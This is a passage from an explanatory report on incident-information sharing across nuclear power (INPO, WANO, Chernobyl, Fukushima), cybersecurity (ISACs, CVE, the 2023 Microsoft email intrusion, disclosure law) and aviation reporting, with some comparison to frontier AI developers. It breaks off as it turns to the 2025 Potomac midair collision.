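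The upper-level reports include recommendations, and INPO checks whether plants have followed them. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant owners, describes how its members prepared for these checks after a Level 1 report in 2017. Staff from other member companies visited each station to make sure it had fully carried out the recommendations before INPO and its international counterpart arrived to grade it. NASA, by contrast, has no authority over those who receive its alerts.

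INPO's inspectors are largely people who run other plants. A full peer review has historically used a team of about 18 to 25 experts. They watch maintenance work, examine how the plant learns from events elsewhere, and put its operators through simulated emergencies. American plants receive either a full review or a smaller visit about every two years. If a full review team finds a large enough gap, it records the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it, as INPO's Jeff Place explains in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026).

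The team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents it to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant. At this private meeting, team members often add subjective comments, including hunches about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. These hunches may be the team's most useful contribution, but an inspector could hardly put them in a public report, where the company's lawyers would contest them.

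Between visits, INPO analyses performance data from every station and sends each station's leaders a summary twice a quarter. Stations in decline get more attention, and INPO puts the worst cases in a category called Special Focus.

### Why companies listen to INPO

The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees argues that the companies learned from Three Mile Island that the public and the regulator would hold all of them responsible for the next accident at any one of them. Even a well-run company therefore had a strong interest in how well the others were run. Rees describes private meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each other's ratings by name, and few of them wanted to explain a poor score to their peers.

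In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power, which owned a nuclear plant, said chief executives' involvement was the key to the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The article attributes that success to this involvement and to INPO's severe but private reviews, rather than to federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment.

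Rees's own evidence suggests that peer pressure works partly because executives know that the NRC may act if they ignore INPO's private criticism. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change much. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to Philadelphia Electric, whose chairman and president soon left.

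The companies also face financial pressure. They insure their plants against damage through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor review can therefore raise a company's premiums even though the public never sees the review. If an accident at an American reactor causes more damage to the public than that plant's own insurance covers, federal law also requires the owners of all American reactors to contribute. The contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor.

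These arrangements partly solve the free-riding problem in Gordon and colleagues' model. Their remedy required someone to verify what each member was doing, and INPO's reviewers do that by walking through the plant. It also helped that most American utilities had their own service territories when INPO began, so a company could help its neighbour run a reactor better without losing customers to it. Frontier AI developers lack that protection because they sell to the same customers.

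### The case against confidentiality

The public learns about serious events at American plants because owners must report them to the NRC, which publishes the reports. But the public normally cannot read INPO's analysis of those events, its recommendations or its ratings of the plants.

*FOIA REQUEST* (2019), a freedom of information request posted on a blog, asked the NRC to publish a series of INPO reports. A safety filing for a new reactor design, the ESBWR, had cited the reports to show how its designers had taken account of past operating experience. One, from December 1984, concerned gate valves that jam because of trapped pressure or changes in temperature. The request argued that the public could not assess the filing without the reports. Such requests face a high legal barrier. In 1992, in a case about INPO reports, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information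 that a company had volunteered and would not normally make public.

Secrecy also makes INPO hard to assess. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant that had given the unheeded warning in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. INPO had existed for more than two decades by then, but outsiders could not read what its reviewers had noticed at the plant or how they had rated it. In 2003 INPO responded to several such events by starting a programme of visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion.

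INPO argues that people speak more freely in private, which is also the reasoning behind NASA's confidential reports. This argument is persuasive for ratings and for the comments made to chief executives. Investors and courts would take an interest in a published score, and companies would start to argue about the number instead of the plant. The argument is less persuasive for an event notice about a jammed valve, which embarrasses nobody once the plant's name is removed and could help a foreign operator or an engineer designing a new reactor.

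### What Soviet operators did not know

More than two years before the accident of 26 April 1986, Soviet engineers measured the flaw that probably destroyed Chernobyl's fourth reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), draws on a Soviet state commission's findings to trace what happened to that knowledge.

Chernobyl used a Soviet reactor design called the RBMK. Water cooled the fuel and absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. If the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so under some conditions the reaction sped up and made still more steam. Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorbed neutrons. Most of these rods had a length of graphite hanging below them, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came back down, it replaced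 this water with graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the first effect of an emergency shutdown could be to speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The first warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant's oldest RBMK reactor, the first of its type, released radioactivity. The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had broken a fuel channel. Specialists who examined the design in 1976 understood that the reactor's own characteristics were to blame, and the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the design, called for a faster shutdown system. Managers of the other RBMK plants never heard the real cause. INSAG blames poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants, and notes that some experts regard the Leningrad accident as a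 precursor to Chernobyl.

Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that after the Leningrad accident, a new rule told operators to shut the reactor down if the margin of control fell below the equivalent of 15 rods in the core. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Dyatlov ran the test that ended in the disaster, so he had a motive to blame the designers, but INSAG also found that the operators did not know what the limit meant for safety. With too few rods in the core, steam had a much stronger effect on the reaction, and the shutdown rods were in positions where they could do harm.

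Of the five layers of an incident report, the plants received part of layer 4, the fix, but not layers 2 and 3. Operators can easily bend an inconvenient rule when they don't know the reason for it. The instruments made this more likely, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

The second, more specific warning came late in 1983, when tests on a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania revealed that inserting the control rods could speed up the reaction. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a page on the Chernobyl plant's website, confirms that tests on the plant's fourth reactor found the same effect that December. This time the chief designer did tell the other plants. He promised changes to the rods and proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211. But he did not change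 the rods, and nobody added the limit to the operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The state commission also found the proposed limit inadequate, because an operator could have obeyed it and still had a margin of only three to five rods.

The conditions arose during a turbine test on 26 April 1986. The crew had let the margin fall below 15 rods and probably did not know its value at the critical time. INSAG judged that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor in the surge that followed, although increasing steam in the core also contributed and the exact trigger may never be known for certain.

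Secrecy then distorted the lesson that other countries received. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the accident almost entirely on operators who had broken the rules, and left out the defect in the rods. INSAG found the account plausible and based its first report on it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect of the rods in 1987, and in 1992 INSAG revised its conclusions and withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. For instance, the Soviet experts had claimed that a rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. INSAG still considered some of the crew's decisions very poor, especially changing the test as they went along.

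Soviet secrecy kept plant managers from learning the truth about Leningrad, but secrecy was not the only problem. After Ignalina, a warning did go out, and it led to no action. The Soviet system had no equivalent of the INPO team that returns to a plant and grades how it responded to a notice.

### Sharing across borders

The Soviet Union had also failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need to study operating experience systematically. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* attributes Chernobyl to many of the same weaknesses as Three Mile Island. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the disaster brought the eastern and western nuclear industries closer together while the Soviet Union still existed.

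The world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, and it has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its members exchange event reports and send teams to review each other's plants, much as members of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) do, and they keep the results confidential. A Russian engineer can spend two weeks examining how an American crew handles an emergency. Export rules and weapons secrecy restrict what nuclear states can give each other, but reviewers can spot unsafe habits, such as silencing alarms without reading them, without seeing the reactor's drawings.

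WANO started without INPO's leverage over its members. It has no single national regulator or common insurer behind it, and its reviews were voluntary at first. Members did not agree to a fixed schedule of at least one review every four years until after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Governments have their own channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run jointly. It covers power plants, and Wei and Heim note that the IAEA has separate systems for research reactors and fuel cycle facilities. Each participating country appoints a coordinator, usually at its nuclear regulator, who selects events with lessons for other countries. A report describes the event, analyses its causes and lists the corrective actions, so it includes layers 1 to 4. The database holds several thousand reports, but the public can read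 only periodic summaries.

| Channel | Who reports | Who may read |
|---|---|---|
| NRC event reports | Owners of American plants, by law | Anyone |
| INPO event reports | INPO, using events at members' plants | INPO members and participants |
| INPO plant reviews | Teams of INPO staff and people from other plants | The plant's chief executive, and others under a policy set by INPO's board |
| WANO event reports | Operators | WANO members |
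| International Reporting System | National coordinators | Approved regulators, operators and technical bodies in participating countries |

A regulator decides what enters the international system, so an operator's embarrassing near miss may never be reported there if the regulator does not know about it or thinks it unimportant. The larger weakness is in how lessons are received and used. In 2006 the two agencies said that almost all of the roughly 200 events reported from 2002 to 2005 had happened before in some form. They concluded that well-known remedies were either not reaching the people who needed them or not being applied rigorously and in time.

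### Fukushima: a lesson received and not used

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, belonged to WANO and had access to warnings from floods at other plants. In December 1999, a storm drove water over the sea defences of the Blayais plant in France, flooding rooms that held safety equipment and disabling some of it. In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras plant in India. TEPCO had also had a small flood at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991, when a leaking seawater pipe put an emergency generator out of action.

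In 2006 Japan's nuclear regulator and its technical advisers held a study group on flooding, partly in response to what happened at Madras, and TEPCO took part. The group found that a tsunami 14 metres above the reference sea level would cut off all power at one of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers estimated that a large earthquake off the coast could produce waves of up to 15.7 metres at the site, whose defences assumed a tsunami of less than 6 metres. Managers put off protective work and asked a civil engineering society to study the method behind the estimate. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about the estimated height flooded the generators and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down.

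The most convincing explanation is that acting on the lesson would have meant admitting the plant was unsafe. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament found in 2012 that TEPCO feared lawsuits and the cost of stopping its reactors, and that a regulator too close to the industry let it delay. Japanese companies and officials had long assured the public that a severe accident could not happen, and building new flood defences would have contradicted that assurance. Managers could also tell themselves that the 2008 estimate rested on a hypothetical earthquake, and some seismologists did dispute it. But that uncertainty was a reason to make cheap improvements, such as sealing the generator rooms or moving spare batteries uphill, while the study went on.

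Secrecy did keep one lesson from reaching Japan's nuclear operators. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site, including its normal power and cooling. It treated the details as sensitive because they could help an attacker. It briefed the Japanese regulator on them, but the regulator did not tell the operators. Japan's parliamentary commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed on the details and TEPCO had put the measures in place.

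## How does cybersecurity share incident information?

The NRC kept its post-2001 safety measures secret because they could help an attacker. Computer security teams face the same risk when sharing information about nearly every incident, since someone is usually planning another attack. They still share indicators, vulnerabilities, and accounts of why defences failed.

In May 2023 hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and began reading email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to certify that a user had logged in properly, and forged logins with it. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

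| Type | What it contains | In the Microsoft case | Usual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A technical trace of an attack that others can search for or block | Addresses of servers the hackers used | Sharing centres and automated feeds |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can use | Business email accounts accepted logins signed with a key for consumer accounts | Coordinated disclosure and the CVE catalogue |
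| Account of failure | Why nobody prevented or noticed the attack | Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys and had no alarm to flag them | Investigations |

Explaining the failure took by far the longest. An indicator can reach other companies within minutes, and Microsoft disabled the stolen key eight days after the State Department contacted it. The Board finished its report on the failure nine months after that contact.

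### Indicators

If a bank detects an attack from a particular internet address, it can block the address and share it so that other banks can block it too. The address reveals almost nothing about the bank's own systems, so the bank loses little by sharing it with competitors. But attackers can quickly rent another server, and blocking an address doesn't fix any weakness in the bank's own systems.

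Competitors exchange much of this information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set them up, and the financial industry's centre opened the next year. Other centres serve electricity companies, hospitals, airlines and carmakers. Members report what they have seen, and the centre's analysts can remove the sender's name, compare the report with others and alert the other members. Like INPO, an ISAC is a trusted intermediary that its members generally fund and govern, but it does not visit them to check whether they acted on an alert.

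A member who reports an attack also wants to control how far the report travels. The Traffic Light Protocol provides standard labels for this. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
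| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A bank that finds hackers inside its payment system might mark the list of affected machines Red, and the hackers' addresses Amber so that other banks can block them. Once it has removed the hackers, it might release a general warning marked Clear. The labels have no legal force of their own, and recipients follow them mainly because anyone who ignores them will stop receiving reports.

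The US government built a faster, automated exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing, which opened in 2016. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a way to receive threat information from companies. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the service. Participants' computers send and receive threat indicators in a standard format for free. CISA must get a private contributor's consent before revealing the contributor's identity to other federal bodies.

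Participation later collapsed. The inspector general's 2024 report, quoted in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The longer series comes from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

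| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most of the fall came from one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million items and left because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. The totals therefore depend more on one or two large contributors than on how willing companies are to share.

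Part of the decline may be due to the kind of free-riding Gordon and colleagues described, since participants can receive indicators without contributing any. Some of it is also due to neglect, as CISA stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without giving a reason, and at least one major organisation found it only through its own research.

It is also unclear how much the indicators help. An audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information, even while participation was growing. Participants interviewed for the 2025 report called the service useful, but only ten of the 135 the auditors approached responded, and those ten may well have been the most satisfied.

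### Vulnerabilities

Thousands of organisations run the same software, so one flaw can affect them all, much as a relief valve stuck at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. But announcing a software flaw also alerts people who want to exploit it. Security researchers therefore use coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a repair, called a patch, and the two sides agree on a date to publish. Many researchers also set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days and then publishes even if the maker has no patch. The deadline prevents a company from holding back a warning, as Babcock & Wilcox did.

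When the flaw becomes public, it normally gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. MITRE, the organisation that also holds the airlines' pooled data, started the catalogue in 1999 and runs it with US government funding. Each flaw gets a number so that everyone knows which one is being discussed. An entry identifies the product and describes the flaw, usually with links to the maker's advice, but need not explain how to carry out an attack. The catalogue is vulnerable because it depends on one government. In April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of running out before CISA extended it.

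The handling of Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) shows how the process works under time pressure. On 1 April 2014 a Google engineer privately reported the flaw to the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. The flaw let an outsider read fragments of a server's memory, which could contain passwords. The developers planned to release a patch on 9 April, but on 7 April they learned that a Finnish company had independently found the same flaw. They reasoned that attackers might find it too, so they published the patch and a warning that day. Publication increased the danger for anyone who had not yet installed the patch. The Canada Revenue Agency took its online services down the next day, but an intruder had already used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

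Coordinated disclosure developed around software that customers install themselves, and it works less well for services that a company runs on its own computers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always register or disclose a flaw if customers don't have to do anything to fix it. Customers then cannot judge how risky the service is, and competitors with similar designs are not alerted to check their own. The most capable AI models also run largely on their developers' computers.

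In the Microsoft case, the State Department contacted the company on 16 June 2023. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June and told the public on 11 July. Microsoft could delay publication because customers had nothing to install. But during those weeks some customers did not know that someone had read their email, and only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

### Accounts of why defences failed

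A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, but generally doesn't explain why the company failed to find it or why nobody noticed the attack. In February 2022 DHS set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to answer such questions about major incidents. The Board was modeled on the NTSB, but its members held other jobs in government and private companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The report on Microsoft was its third.

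The Board interviewed 20 organisations and found that several defences had failed:

- **Old keys.** Microsoft had issued the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to tell staff that a key was too old.
- **Separation.** A key for consumer accounts should never have opened business accounts. Microsoft had begun listing both kinds of key in one place, but had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart.
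- **Detection.** The State Department noticed the attack before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

This covers layers 2 and 3 of an incident report in unusual detail. The Board also recommended fixes, such as giving all cloud customers adequate logs at no extra charge. It found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the break-in was preventable. Another provider could use the report to check the age of its own keys without seeing any of Microsoft's code.

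However, nobody could explain how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses without settling on one. In September 2023 it published a statement that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of this, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Companies that relied on the original statement could have spent months guarding against the wrong problem. As with the Soviet account of Chernobyl, outside investigators were needed to get a faulty explanation withdrawn, though in this case the company cooperated fully.

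In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the Board. This halted its investigation of Salt Typhoon, another hacking group linked to China, which had broken into American telephone companies.

### How lawyers keep the causes unwritten

Without a public investigation, the explanation of a failure usually stays with the company and its lawyers. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how companies and their lawyers handle this information. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how an intruder got in. They spoke to lawyers from 70% of the firms that appeared on more than two cyber insurers' approved lists, and sent all participants a summary of the findings to check.

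The problem comes from two American legal protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including communications with experts who help the lawyer give that advice. Work-product immunity covers documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the investigators, either protection may keep their findings from customers who sue. But courts often ask whether the company would have produced much the same document without the threat of a lawsuit. A report that tells engineers what to repair is useful for learning but harder to protect, because it looks like ordinary business. Showing the report to outsiders can also forfeit attorney-client privilege.

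Lawyers responded in ways that make learning harder. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited investigators' direct contact with the company's staff, and restricted who inside the company could see the conclusions. Lawyers also frequently refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. The company's own engineers may then never receive a proper account of the failure, and there is no document to share with a competitor.

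The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and they did not interview companies' in-house general counsel. But lawyers certainly have the opportunity, since the security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. One investigator described working for a company lawyer who specialised in property and knew nothing about the relevant security standards.

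Schwarcz and colleagues propose making investigations confidential, whether or not a lawyer runs them, and requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write frankly, and courts and regulators would still get the facts they need to hold careless companies responsible. The bar on using NTSB reports in civil suits is similar, since people can still sue using other evidence.

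### The law in late 2026

The 2015 Act protects companies that voluntarily share indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) lists limits on liability, an exemption from freedom of information requests, and a guarantee that sharing does not waive legal privilege. According to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026), the Act also protects companies under antitrust law, which competitors might otherwise fear they would break by exchanging information. These protections suit a list of hostile addresses much better than a frank account of why managers postponed a repair, because such an account is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure.

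Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days in early 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend the Act to 2035. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. Computer Weekly reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, so a permanent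 lapse could do more damage.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes a wider shift in US cybersecurity policy from voluntary standards to mandatory reporting. The main example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA's proposed rule under the Act would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so the reporting requirements were not yet in force.

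The European Union has two sets of reporting duties. The NIS2 directive applies to organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, through laws that each member state passes. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices, and set 11 September 2026 as the start date for their reporting.

| Law | What organisations must report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
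| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| NIS2 (EU) | Significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Flaws that attackers are already using; severe incidents affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident |

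These laws require more than indicators. A final report under NIS2 must give the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered the incident. CIRCIA requires organisations to describe, where applicable, the defences they had in place. It also bars the reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits, which removes one of the reasons lawyers advise silence. But the reports go to an authority, and competitors learn only what it passes on. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. Whether these explain why defences failed will depend on how candid the reports are and whether CISA has the staff to analyse them. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce by the end of 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026), and has since begun hiring again.

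### What an adversary changes

Unlike a storm that causes a plane crash, hackers can read incident reports and change their methods. When Microsoft disabled the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. An attacker who sees defenders share an indicator can likewise switch to another server.

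Patches cause a harder problem, because an attacker can often compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch repaired, and attack organisations that have not installed it. The US government now requires federal agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. AI gives defenders less time, because advanced systems can find and exploit flaws at machine speed, as 35 business associations pointed out in the November 2026 letter that MeriTalk describes. The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where companies and government agencies work together to detect and patch flaws quickly. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the protections of the 2015 Act, according to Federal News Network.

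Even a confidential report can be dangerous if it describes a flaw that has no patch. While the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that the 24-hour reporting rule would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or governments could use for their own hacking. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases, so fewer people see the flaw, but the list still exists. However, the rule covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already using, so without reports, defenders would know less than that attacker.

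Timing therefore matters more in cybersecurity than in aviation. A crew's report of a misread chart can go to other airlines the same day, and nobody will use it to cause a crash. An explanation of a software flaw can help attackers until most users have installed the fix. Explanations of bad management carry less of that risk. Microsoft had replaced its stolen key by the time the Board publicly described it, so the description was of little use to another hacker but could still prompt a competitor to look for its own old keys.

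## Does shared incident learning reduce accidents?

Sharing incident reports prevents an accident only if people report what went wrong, someone changes something in response, and the change removes a real danger. A programme can complete one step and fail at the next. TEPCO, for example, received flood warnings but did not move its generators. There is good evidence that legal protection increases reporting. The evidence that reports lead to changes is mixed, and the evidence that those changes reduce accidents is mostly indirect.

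### Does protection bring in more reports?

Denmark is the clearest test case because it first weakened the protection of aviation reports and then strengthened it. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, reviewed the Danish system for the country's aviation regulator. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the regulator to disclose the contents of the reports it held. Airlines objected, and accident investigators stopped sending the regulator extra information. In 1998, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

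Danish air traffic controllers were reluctant to report too. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained why on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law in 2001, and the new rules took effect that August. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) sets out the three main provisions. Staff must report safety events, it is illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and nobody can be prosecuted on the basis of their own report. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the immunity applies only if staff report within 72 hours, and it does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs.

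| Type of report | Year before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation (aircraft closer together than the rules allow) | 15 | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Reports of events in flight | Not given | Up by more than 75% over two years |

The rise from 15 to 980 reports overstates how much more willing controllers became to report. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, and reports of those roughly tripled. Most of the other 900 or so concerned kinds of events that controllers had not previously reported. These reports may still be valuable, since milder events can be precursors to accidents.

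Immunity was also only one of several changes. The law made it an offence not to report, and the air traffic control company, Naviair, hired investigators, introduced electronic forms and briefed its controllers on the new system. The drop after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality itself matters, because the main change then was that outsiders could read the reports.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility stopped when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Three controllers were prosecuted, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, linked the case to a 50% drop in reports, according to the journalist Julian Moxon.

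Reporting can be nearly complete when people have little to fear from it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Bird strikes may be reported more often than other incidents, though, because they are rarely the pilot's fault and often dent the aircraft.

### More danger or more candour?

A rise in reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more honest about it. The Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, show how hard it is to tell. The regulator's analysts noticed the problem in the new reports, and in autumn 2002 the regulator ran a safety campaign aimed at airlines, flying schools and clubs. They traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights.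 Christensen gives the number of incursions in private aviation:

| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

Reported incursions may have jumped in 2003 only because the campaign taught pilots to recognise and report them. The later fall is more encouraging, because Danish aviation staff still filed about 3,700 reports a year on average, so they had not simply lost interest in reporting. But the figures are not adjusted for the number of flights, there is no similar airport to compare with, and counts often fall after a peak without any intervention. The campaign probably helped, but it is impossible to tell from these figures by how much.

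Hospital incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared nursing units and found more recorded medication errors in those with better leadership, most likely because nurses there were less afraid to admit mistakes. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) found no significant link between how many incidents English hospitals reported and how many of their patients died. A regulator that treated a high count as a sign of danger could therefore punish the hospitals that report most honestly.

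### Do reports lead to changes?

Some shared reports clearly help prevent accidents. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower, and reported it through the voluntary programme for airline staff. They explained that they could see only the taxiway's lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could fix the problem before another crew made the same mistake. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), which describes this case, also reports that pooled airline data had prompted the last 22 safety measures adopted by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of government and industry. Few of CAST's earlier measures had come from such data, so the data seem to have become more useful as the programme matured. However, the FAA was describing its own programme, and a count of measures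 does not show how much each one improved safety.

The results in healthcare are weaker. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that patients did better or that hospital culture changed. Harm to patients is hard to measure and has many causes, so these results don't prove that reporting fails. But after years of reporting, hospitals could not show the benefit its supporters had expected.

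Carl Macrae's *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) argues that health services copied aviation badly, by concentrating on collecting as many reports as possible and treating the totals as a measure of safety, when the value of a report lies in the investigation that follows. England's national system was receiving more than a million reports a year, far more than anyone could investigate properly. In 2022 the English health service introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which lets hospitals concentrate on the incidents they can learn most from, instead of having to investigate every event above a set level of harm.

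Macrae's criticism is persuasive, but aviation has also collected warnings without acting on them.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

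The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the airport's runways. Helicopters there had to stay at or below 200 feet. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path. The gap was smaller further out over the river. The helicopter was above its limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

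Several databases contained signs of the danger:

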